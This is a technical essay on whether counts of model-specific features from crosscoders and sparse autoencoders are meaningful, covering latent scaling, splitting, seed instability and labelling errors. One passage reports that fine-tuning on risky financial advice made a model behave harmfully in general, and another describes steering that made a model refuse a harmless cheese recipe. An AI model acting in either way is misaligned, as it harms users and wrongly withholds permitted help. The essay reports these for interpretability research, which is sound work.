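A high ratio shows that a feature was wrongly attributed to one model, but not why. To find the cause, Minder and colleagues split each model's activations into the part the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, then repeat the calculation on each. This gives a reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ for the first part and an error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ for the second. Before calculating the error ratio, they move the feature's own contribution from the reconstruction to the error.

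In the shrinkage example above, the base model's error contains 0.4 of the concept and the chat model's contains 1, so the error ratio is 0.4. The reconstruction ratio is 0 because nothing in the base reconstruction represents the concept. In decoupling, the twin feature supplies the concept to the base reconstruction, so the reconstruction ratio is 1 and the error ratio is near 0. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. The shrinkage example therefore fails on the error ratio, and the decoupling example fails on the reconstruction ratio.

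### How many features survive

They trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 features and roughly 100 active at a time. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. The table counts features whose relative decoder norm is at least 0.9. "False" means latent scaling gave a ratio above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: exclusive | of which false | BatchTopK: exclusive | of which false |
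|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model before and after more training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

For Gemma, 1,044 of the 3,176 L1 features remain after filtering, compared with 133 of the 134 from BatchTopK. An analyst who sorted the unfiltered L1 list into categories would mostly be categorizing features that the base model shares.

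The false features also affect behaviour less. Minder and colleagues added sets of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much the next-token predictions differed from the chat model's own. They ranked 3,176 features from each crosscoder by relative decoder norm. With BatchTopK, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a reply, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. When they ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as with BatchTopK.

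Many of the BatchTopK features are easy to interpret. One is active on requests for harmful instructions and another on stereotypes about groups of people. When the researchers asked the model how to make cheese, strengthening the first feature produced a statement that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, and strengthening the second produced a warning about harmful stereotypes. Both responses then continued with text about cheese.

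The SimPO study used both BatchTopK and latent scaling, so shrinkage and decoupling probably account for little of its counts of 113 and 92. Its direct comparison, in which Boughorbel and colleagues found no model-specific features, resembles the last two rows of the table. Those rows also compare a model that had already been through instruction or reasoning training with a further-trained version of it, and BatchTopK also yielded none. But in the medical comparison, 13 features had both ratios below 0.2 and 158 had both below 0.6, so the norm test can give a count of zero even when latent scaling would pick out some features.

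### The total depends on the tool

The choice of ratio matters just as much for base and chat models. In the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder, 134 features pass the norm test. If the test instead requires both latent-scaling ratios to fall below a limit, 301 features pass at 0.2, 979 at 0.4 and 2,035 at 0.6. All four counts come from the same trained dictionary, and the largest is fifteen times the smallest. The training text matters too. About 40% of the 134 features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Another group had trained a smaller L1 crosscoder on the same two models, using text without those markers, and it had only 265 chat-only features. Minder and colleagues suspect that the missing markers partly explain this.

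BatchTopK is also biased towards shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one. BatchTopK selects the shared feature because its total reduction is 1.2, although the exclusive feature is more important to its model. They tried selecting active features separately for each model, which produced more chat-only features, but the extra ones suffered from decoupling.

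Anthropic compares the standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary, which is good at matching "sun" with "soleil" but bad at finding words that only one language has. The exclusive features it does learn tend to be broad. In a toy model, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave a crosscoder 1,024 places for 700 true concepts, and the exclusive features were active more often than the shared ones. With 4,096 places for 450 concepts, the difference disappeared. Crosscoders trained on real models seem to be short of places too, since even the largest feature dictionaries are far from covering everything a model represents. To be included, an exclusive feature then has to cover what several narrower features would, but a count records it as one.

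One way to avoid the bias is not to train on both models jointly. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to find its chat-specific features. They also trained a "diff-SAE" on the differences between the two models' activations, so the dictionary only has to describe what changed. With each method they found many more chat-specific features than with the crosscoder, and the features were highly interpretable.

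The diff-SAE also captured more of what makes the chat model behave differently. In the same kind of test as before, its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the models' predictions, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. The part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60% when used by itself, so a count of the crosscoder's features leaves out at least as much relevant information as it includes. A diff-SAE with only 2,304 features still closed 82%. Two dictionaries can therefore describe the behavioural difference about equally well even when one has many times more features to sort into categories.

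The choice of tool also affects which features are identified as chat-specific. If the chat model uses an old concept in a new context, a crosscoder can learn a chat-specific feature for the new use. An SAE trained on the chat model alone will tend to have a single feature for both uses, and Dumas and colleagues expect it to miss the change.

Jiralerspong and Bricken instead use a dedicated-feature crosscoder. Before training, they reserve part of the dictionary for model A and part for model B, and fix the other model's directions in each part at exactly zero. Reconstruction errors in model B then don't affect A's reserved features, so training doesn't push those features to become shared.

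They tested the design on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, particularly when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, but it usually produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts wrongly identified as exclusive, and others matched no concept. This can be acceptable in a safety audit, because a person can examine and dismiss a false positive but can't examine a feature that was never found. False positives are a bigger problem for counting, because each one adds to the total and to the count for some category.

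A more basic problem with counting is that the researcher decides how many exclusive features there will be. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B using reserved shares of 1%, 3% and 5%, and 5% of their 131,072-feature dictionary is about 6,550 features. That number follows from a setting they chose, so it doesn't measure anything about Llama or Qwen. They don't use it as a measurement, and they say that most of the features they identify as exclusive reflect no meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend using the method to list candidates to check by other means. Even the useful findings varied between training runs. All three runs at 5% found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but only two found Llama's feature for American exceptionalism. In preliminary trials comparing base and fine-tuned models, as the SimPO study does, they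 ran into "mirror features", a problem they link to the symmetry that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe.

### Cut-offs fitted to the data

A cut-off such as 0.9 is a convention. Researchers can instead derive cut-offs from the data by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the scores and placing boundaries between the curves. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, did this for six preference-training methods, including SimPO and DPO, each applied to a Llama, a Qwen and a SmolLM model of three to four billion parameters. They scored each feature with Jiralerspong and Bricken's formula, which here gives the aligned model's share of the combined length, and sorted the features into base-only, shared and aligned-only groups.

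This should work if the scores form separate groups, but the published cut-offs suggest that they mostly did not. In 17 of the 18 runs, a feature counts as aligned-only if its score is above 0.50. At 0.50 the two directions are equally long, so a feature whose direction is 1% longer in the aligned model would qualify. The 0.9 cut-off used by Minder and colleagues corresponds to 0.83 on this scale. The boundary for base-only features is 0.40 in all 18 runs, so the base direction must be at least 1.5 times as long as the aligned one. Fits to 18 different sets of scores are unlikely to agree to four decimal places, so these values are probably limits built into the procedure. In the same 17 runs, the "low" threshold for shared features is also higher than the "high" one.

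The exception is Llama trained with ORPO, where the aligned-only cut-off is 0.78. That training badly damaged the model, cutting its average score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12. Perhaps only a change that drastic produced a distinct group that the fit could separate.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that SimPO "largely preserve[s]" the geometry of the model it starts from. The better evidence for this is from their probes, which don't depend on the cut-offs. They trained a probe to predict from a model's activations which of two answers AI raters had preferred. After SimPO, the probe's accuracy went from 84.4% to 84.6% on Llama and from 89.0% to 89.1% on Qwen, and stayed at 76.6% on SmolLM. After KTO, which learns from ratings of single answers, accuracy was between 92% and 97%.

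The "base" models in the SimPO study had already learned to follow instructions. The comparison is therefore like the one Boughorbel and colleagues first made and then abandoned, and the outcome is similar. This makes it more likely that much of the gap between 113 and 92 features comes from the crosscoders and not from SimPO.

The training set-up is a reason not to put much weight on this, though. Sinha and colleagues trained for one pass over the data and adjusted only small add-on matrices in the attention layers, on models less than half the size of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma. SimPO hardly changed these models' benchmark scores (Qwen went from 7.35 to 7.33, and Llama from 6.33 to 6.62), whereas the SimPO version of Gemma rose in the LMArena rankings. Light training that changes behaviour so little probably changes the internals little too. Sinha and colleagues' crosscoders also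 read activations only at the last token of the prompt, and about 95% of the features were dead. DPO lowered the probe's accuracy by about four percentage points on Llama and Qwen but left it unchanged on SmolLM, so a result for SimPO on these three models may not hold for Gemma.

### Changes that add no exclusive feature

Even a perfect test for exclusive features would miss any change that works through features the model already had. Earlier research that Minder and colleagues review suggests that fine-tuning mostly works this way, although they consider the evidence inconclusive.

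The simplest such change is in strength. If fine-tuning makes a refusal feature's direction 50% longer, its relative decoder norm rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the feature still doesn't count as exclusive. To reach 0.9, the direction has to become five times as long as in the base model. A model could therefore refuse far more often because all its refusal features had grown by half, with no change in the number of exclusive safety features. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, more than 11,000 features fall outside Minder and colleagues' three classes (base-only, shared and chat-only), so a comparison of exclusive features omits them.

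Near the cut-off, a small change in a feature can add it to the count or remove it. Suppose instruction tuning makes a feature five times as long as in the base model, and further training trims it to four and a half times. The score drops from 0.9 to 0.89, and the feature disappears from the second model's list although the two fine-tuned models hardly differ. Latent scaling also uses cut-offs, so it has the same problem on a different scale. The two models in the SimPO study differ by one safety feature, so a single borderline case could erase or double the difference.

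Fine-tuning can also turn a feature's direction, so that the same concept affects later layers differently. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe shared features whose directions in the two models diverge as "same features, used differently". Such features may be very common. In the BatchTopK crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, about 24,000 of the 62,373 shared features (39%) have a cosine similarity of 0.9 or less, so their two directions differ by at least 26 degrees. By comparison, 134 features are chat-only. Some of the divergence may be noise, since a crosscoder has little data for estimating the direction of a rarely active feature.

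A third possibility is that the direction stays the same but is active on different texts. Of the 109 twin pairs in the L1 crosscoder, about 60% were active mainly in different contexts, and a few were almost never active together. The base and chat models appear to represent these concepts identically but apply them to different things. Minder and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one with a new pattern of activity. Both can be listed as exclusive to one model, and a label such as "refusal of harmful requests" would fit either.

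A feature can be on the list even if the other model has the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken make this point about their Qwen feature for Communist Party alignment. Llama may also contain information about the party's positions, but they claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction for those positions with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and that this direction affects what Qwen writes.

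## Whether features are units that can be counted

To count model-specific features, an analyst needs a rule for when two features are the same, even if the test for finding them is perfect. The number of features a concept gets depends on the size of the dictionary, the training text, the settings and the random seed, and nothing in the model's activations determines what that number should be.

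Researchers who need a rule for when two features are the same usually require the cosine similarity of their directions to be at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. The threshold is a matter of judgement. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes and used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4, or 66 degrees, for Gemma 2 2B. The SimPO study counts every dictionary entry that passes its test as one feature.

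Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, spell out what a dictionary would have to be like for its features to serve as units. Ideally, features and concepts would correspond one to one, so that no feature mixes unrelated concepts and no concept has two features. If the second condition fails, the number of features in a category $j$ is

$$n_j=\sum_{i\in j} m_i$$

where the sum runs over the category's concepts and $m_i$ is the number of features that the dictionary has for concept $i$. Only if every $m_i$ equals 1 does counting features amount to counting concepts.

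Suppose a model has six safety concepts and six coding concepts, and a small dictionary has one feature for each. Safety then accounts for 6 of the 12 features, or 50%. A larger dictionary splits each safety concept into three features but still has one feature for each coding concept. Although the model hasn't changed, safety now accounts for 18 of the 24 features, or 75%.

Log-ratios don't help with this. If $c_j$ is the number of concepts in a category and $\bar m_j$ the average number of features per concept, then

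$$\frac{n_{\text{safety}}}{n_{\text{coding}}}=\frac{c_{\text{safety}}}{c_{\text{coding}}}\times\frac{\bar m_{\text{safety}}}{\bar m_{\text{coding}}}$$

which in the example is 18/6 = 1 × 3. Taking a ratio removes the total, but the second factor stays. It drops out only if the dictionary splits both categories to the same extent.

Nobody can determine $m_i$ for a real model, because nobody has a list of the model's concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features, some of them correlated and many arranged in hierarchies. One of its measures, "uniqueness", is the number of different true features that the learned features track, divided by the number of learned features. If uniqueness were 0.6, a list of 19 safety features would track about 11 different concepts. None of the SAE designs it tested had perfect scores,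 even though the artificial data satisfied the linear representation hypothesis by construction.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is the most familiar way for $m_i$ to change. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Leask and colleagues cite another well-known case, a feature for base64, which is a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, this feature splits into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

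A concept can also have no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. They checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had about an even chance of having a feature if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A combination of other features can still represent a concept that lacks its own in the reconstruction. For example, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for New York State together specify New York City.

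The SimPO study's crosscoders have 114,688 features. If the same rule of thumb held for them, a concept would need to occur about once in every 115,000 tokens, or roughly 1,700 times in the 200 million tokens of training text, to have an even chance of getting its own feature. A category's count would then depend on how many of its concepts occur that often in the particular mixture of web pages and chatbot conversations. Adding more conversations about medicine to the mixture would produce more medical features, regardless of the model's medical knowledge.

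Feature absorption affects nested concepts. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, gives the example of pigs and mammals. Every text about a pig is also about a mammal, so a dictionary with one feature for each concept would have to activate both features on every such text. It can activate only one if it instead learns a "pig" feature that also carries the mammal information and a "mammal" feature that is active on every mammal except pigs.

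Absorption lowers the L1 penalty in an SAE that has one, because the penalty depends on the summed strength of the active features. Suppose the pig and mammal directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and each is present at strength 1. Two separate features have a summed strength of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the activations just as well with a strength of only $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$. In a TopK SAE, using one feature instead of two frees a place among the $k$ active features. *A is for Absorption* (2024), which studied the effect in small artificial examples, found signs of it in TopK SAEs too. It also found partial absorption, in which the general feature stays weakly active alongside the specific one.

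According to *SAEBench*, a feature for words starting with S might be active on 95% of them and inactive on the other 5% for no apparent reason. Measuring how common such gaps are requires another threshold. In one test, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a word as fully absorbed if the main features for its first letter are practically zero and a single other feature supplies at least 40% of the letter's signal.

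Absorption is a problem for counts by category because the general concept ends up in features with narrower labels. Suppose two models represent "request for dangerous information". One model's dictionary has a single general feature for it. In the other's, features for explosives, poisons and malware have absorbed most of it. The first dictionary adds one feature to the safety category, while the second may add one to safety, two to chemistry and one to coding.

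In a third pattern, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, two features have nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. In a dictionary of about 65,000 features for the small model Pythia 160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. Adding either direction to the model's activations where neither feature was active raised the probability of the same target word by a similar amount. The pair counts as two features if features are defined by what activates them, but looks more like one if they are defined by their downstream effects. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, so they would be merged at a threshold of 0.7 and counted separately at 0.75.

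Near-duplicates are also spread unevenly. Zhang and Wang ranked features across more than 600 SAEs by their average share of the total activation. In the typical SAE, the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per feature as the average for all active features. The concepts that contribute most to the activations may therefore be the most likely to appear more than once on a list.

### What a larger dictionary adds

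Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, their term for a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. The number of features active at once rose only from about 35 to 44, although the largest dictionary was 128 times the size of the smallest.

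Researchers tested the extra features in a larger dictionary by adding them to a smaller one. If adding a feature improved the reconstruction, the feature carried new information. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and was now representing it twice. The new features tended to have a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new in this sense, including one for the phrase "make sure". The other 879 represented information that the smallest dictionary already represented with 768 features or fewer.

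The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, while many features in the larger ones were combinations of concepts. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. Sparse training rewards this even though the nine features contain no new information. Combining concepts also breaks the formula for $n_j$. Each of the six concepts now appears in three features, which adds up to 18, but the dictionary has only nine.

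To find such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features of its own and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The parts of the Albert Einstein feature included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Those of the rugby feature included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. As a check, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of a feature's parts and had to pick the right feature out of five. It succeeded 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. However, the decomposition accounts for only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts describe each feature roughly.

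The effect of dictionary size also appears in model diffing. *Delta-Crosscoder* tested its method on models with a known, narrow change, such as training on risky financial advice that makes a model behave badly more generally. With a dictionary five times as large as the number of activations per token, the change typically appeared as one or two features that affected behaviour when steered. With a dictionary 32 times as large, it appeared as about six related features, which were associated with distinct harmful behaviours and each affected behaviour when steered. Both counts are valid. The larger dictionary has about 114,000 features, the same as the SimPO study's crosscoders, so a single trained-in tendency could plausibly account for six features in a list like that study's, where the whole safety class has 19.

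As a control, *Delta-Crosscoder* compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Each feature's score was one of its two lengths divided by their sum, so equal lengths would give 0.5. Every feature outside the shared part of the dictionary scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not report a difference where there was none. This control doesn't show whether a change that appears as six features in one run would appear as six in the next.

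### The case for fixed units

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that features are real units. It assumes a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation vector is the exact sum of a limited number of "atomic" features. Under this assumption, it proves that the atomic dictionary is in a sense the only efficient one. No other dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly can use fewer features at once, and any dictionary with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

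The theorem requires the strengths of concepts that occur together to vary freely. The nine-feature dictionary for the coloured shapes works if every blue square is equally blue and equally square, because a single direction then describes them all. The theorem rules that dictionary out when blueness and squareness vary separately, since no single direction can reproduce the whole range of blue squares.

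Real dictionaries are too small and only approximate, so Peng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary that is too small still learns the most common atoms. As it grows, it learns progressively rarer ones. This result leads to predictions that conflict with the usual account of splitting, and the researchers tested them on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

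At the usual matching threshold of 0.7, about 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15%.

They also found that a general feature lost through splitting can come back. The smallest dictionary for one of the models had a feature for words beginning with "a" that was active on nearly all of them. At 2,048 features, its counterpart was active on only 24% of the words beginning with "ab" and 34% of those beginning with "ap", which had their own features. The general feature recovered in the largest dictionaries. This drop in coverage disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as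 many active features at a time as the largest ones. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from limiting the number of active features too tightly.

This supports treating features as real, at least if it carries over from embedding models to the internal activations of chatbots, but it helps much less with counting. The roughly 3,000 persistent features in the 4,096-feature dictionary would make up just over 2% of the largest one. Even if features could not be split further, a count would depend on how many rare concepts the dictionary includes, and some categories may have more rare concepts than others. For example, a model might have six coding concepts, all common, and 36 safety concepts, of which six are common and 30 rare. Safety would make up 50% of the features in a small dictionary that learns only the common concepts and 86% in a large one that learns them all, even though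 no feature was split.

The theory supports a more limited use of counts. If two models have the same atoms with the same frequencies, dictionaries of the same size trained on the same text should recover mostly the same common features. A large difference between their counts would then need an explanation. How large the difference would have to be depends on how much the list of features changes when only the random seed is different.

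### Training the dictionary again

SAE training starts from random weights and can reach many different solutions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the decoder directions and once for the encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

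By this standard, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, while dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

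Many of the unmatched features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of whether another model could use it to predict where the feature was active. The best available match in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and was active on fragments of longer words. Features found in more dictionaries had better labels on average, but a feature with a convincing label may still not appear when another dictionary is trained.

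In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of each feature separately. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each feature, checked how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a similar direction. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none.

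Estimates of feature stability vary widely, partly because studies differ widely in what they count as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports the lowest estimate, and then increases stability by adding a penalty on large weights to the training loss.

| Study | Model | Features in dictionary | Similarity required in | Features that reappear |
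|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | about 32,000 | encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | decoder | about 75% on average |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia 70M | 16,384 | encoder and decoder | under 2% |
| Jedryszek and Crook, with penalty | Pythia 70M | 1,699 live | encoder and decoder | about 35% |

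Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap fell as they made dictionaries larger or allowed more active features, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones. This makes it harder to choose a crosscoder design, because the L1 penalty produces false exclusive features that BatchTopK, a close relative of TopK, avoids.

The last two rows of the table come from the same layer of the same model, but the number of live features differs almost tenfold. The penalty drove most of the weights to zero and left 1,699 features, which still did well on standard tests. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from arriving at a suitable dictionary size, though they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size to check. If someone compared a penalised dictionary for one model with an unpenalised one for another, the penalty alone would make the totals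 differ enormously, so the difference couldn't be used to compare the models.

Good reconstruction is the usual check on an SAE's quality, but it is not evidence that the SAE's list of features is reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, the reconstruction was generally very close to the reference, but only 29% of the features matched. With 5 million, the reconstruction was only modestly worse, but 2% of the features matched. Given what Paulo and Belrose found, some of the mismatch would probably remain with any amount of data.

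### One region, several sets of directions

When a feature does not reappear in a dictionary trained with a different seed, the new dictionary may have missed the concept, or it may have described the same region of activation space with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that much of the instability was of the second kind. The unstable features of one dictionary together occupied a region with fewer dimensions than the stable features did, and this region closely matched those found with other seeds.

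A small example shows how a region can be reproducible when none of its features are. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another run learns

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

These are also perpendicular and of length 1, and they span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between an old direction and a new one is 2/3, just below 0.7. By the usual rule, all three features have disappeared and three new ones have replaced them, though in this example the count at least stays at three.

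The number of features for a concept may not stay the same if the concept has a curved shape. Leask and colleagues mention that in GPT-2, the activations for the days of the week form a loop when a group of SAE features reconstructs them. An SAE can only approximate a loop with separate directions, and the number of directions depends on how close the fit has to be.

Suppose the features sit at equal distances around a circle, and only the one nearest to a given point is active. With four features, the worst-placed points lose half of their squared length in the reconstruction. They lose 19% with seven features, 7% with twelve, and less than 2% with 24. A larger dictionary has room for a closer fit, so it will tend to use more features for the same circle. Merging similar features doesn't settle the number. Neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with seven features and 0.71 with eight,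 so a merging threshold between those values would keep the seven separate but combine the eight into one.

Researchers don't yet know how much of a language model's activity has this kind of structure. Paulo and Belrose suggest that SAEs trained from different seeds may approximate curved features with straight directions in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 account by Bhalla and colleagues, in which a concept with several dimensions allows more than one valid set of features, so SAEs trained from different seeds should be expected to disagree. In Gerasimov and colleagues' own artificial data, where the true features lay in a space of few dimensions, SAEs recovered the space but not the individual features. An analyst could count regions instead of directions, but would then need a rule for where one region ends and the next begins.

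### Could the totals be stable anyway?

A defender of category counts can accept nearly all of this, because the claim that safety features make up 18% of a dictionary does not require any particular feature to persist after retraining. A retrained dictionary might contain different safety features but about the same proportion of them, just as two opinion polls question different people and still find about the same percentage of voters for each party.

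Some of the evidence favours this view. If the regions are reproducible and each takes up a similar number of features every time, the totals should be steadier than the individual features. Templeton and colleagues also found that the frequency at which a concept gets its own feature was similar for elements, cities, animals and foods, so a dictionary of a given size seems to cover these categories similarly. Individual unstable features also have little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable features, and sets of unstable ones four times as large because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones clearly damaged them.

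The poll comparison also gives a way to estimate how much the totals would vary. Suppose two runs on the same pair of models each list 100 exclusive features, about 18 of them for safety. If 75 features reappear and the other 25 fall into the safety category independently, each with a probability of 18%, the standard deviation of the difference between the two safety counts is

$$\sqrt{2\times 25\times 0.18\times 0.82}\approx 2.7$$

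That is 15% of the safety count. If only 30 features reappear, the standard deviation is 4.5 features, or 25%. The SimPO study's two lists, which are about this long, differ by one safety feature. For lists of 10,000 features, the percentages fall to 1.5% and 2.5%. The defence is therefore plausible for a whole dictionary but weak for the short lists of exclusive features used in model diffing.

The totals would vary less than this if each region reliably took up the same number of features, and they would vary more if related features tend to appear together, as noted earlier.

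The categories probably also differ in stability. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, the word "substring" appears in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of the labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. A category for formatting or word fragments would therefore change more between runs than one for meanings. It might also grow with dictionary size, if the extra unstable features in larger dictionaries are of the same kind.

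Splitting would still be a problem even if the totals were perfectly stable. If the two models' dictionaries have the same size and training text, splitting would cancel out in the comparison provided that fine-tuning had no influence on how finely a dictionary divides a concept, but it could well have some. SAEs minimise squared error, so if fine-tuning doubles the strength of a concept, the error from describing its variations with a single feature quadruples, and splitting the concept reduces the error by more. The count for that category could then rise because an old concept has become stronger, even though the number of things the model represents has not changed.

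The studies of random seeds measure whether individual features reappear, which doesn't settle whether each category's share of the features stays the same. To test this for a single model, someone with a set of dictionaries like the 96 for GPT-2 could take ten of them and mix their features together. They could then label and sort all the features in the same way, without showing the labelling model which dictionary each came from, and measure how much each category's share varies between dictionaries. At the price of $200 per million features that Paulo and colleagues report, labelling ten such dictionaries would cost about $33. Repeating the test with dictionaries of several sizes would show whether the shares change with dictionary size.

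For model diffing, the rerun test proposed earlier for the SimPO study would serve the same purpose if it covered at least two dictionary sizes. A difference in safety share would have to exceed the spread between seeds and keep the same sign at every size. The analyst should also count features before and after merging those with similar directions. If the difference disappears after merging, it came from how finely the dictionaries divided the concepts. Pooling features from several seeds before counting, as Gerasimov and colleagues did to build a more stable dictionary, would reduce the spread between runs but not remove the dependence on size.

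## How errors in the labels change the counts

The SimPO study's percentages depend on about 200 short descriptions that Claude 3 Opus wrote, one for each model-specific feature. If a description was wrong, the feature probably went into the wrong category. One list has 18 safety features and the other has 19, so a few such mistakes could change the result. Boughorbel and colleagues published the whole prompt, so readers can see what evidence Claude had.

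### What the labelling model saw

The prompt gives Claude the documents that most strongly activate one feature, but none in which the feature is weakly active or inactive. It also doesn't mention any marking of the active tokens, so Claude apparently had to infer which part of each document activated the feature.

Suppose a feature's top documents are all requests for instructions on making explosives. The labels "harmful requests", "chemistry questions" and "how-to questions" all describe these documents correctly, but could go into three different categories. Documents that don't activate the feature would help rule out some labels. For example, if the feature is inactive on other how-to questions, the label "how-to questions" is wrong.

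Leaving the active tokens unmarked can cause a different mistake. In the smaller Gemma model that Minder and colleagues studied, about 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers between the user's turns and the model's. If a feature like that happened to be strongest in conversations about medicine, someone reading whole documents would probably call it a medical feature.

Claude also had to rate its confidence in each label as low, medium or high, but the paper includes neither the ratings nor any test of the labels. Boughorbel and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models label features reliably. They describe their procedure as similar to that of Paulo and colleagues, who, however, also scored their labels.

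### Testing a label on new text

A good label should let a reader predict where the feature will be active in new text. Paulo and colleagues introduced detection scoring to measure this. For each feature, they took 100 passages that activate it and 100 that don't. The activating passages included ten from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths. A second language model read the label and judged which passages activated the feature. Guessing would score about 0.5.

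Labels written from only the strongest examples, like those in the SimPO study, missed a larger share of a feature's activity when that activity was weaker. A test that used only the strongest passages would not have revealed the problem.

Paulo and Belrose used detection scoring on every label in two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M. The average score was 0.72, but a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62, which is not far above guessing, and a quarter scored above 0.80. The SimPO study's labels may be better or worse. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give, scoring all 205 features would have cost just over a dollar with Llama 3.1 70B, or about $11 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

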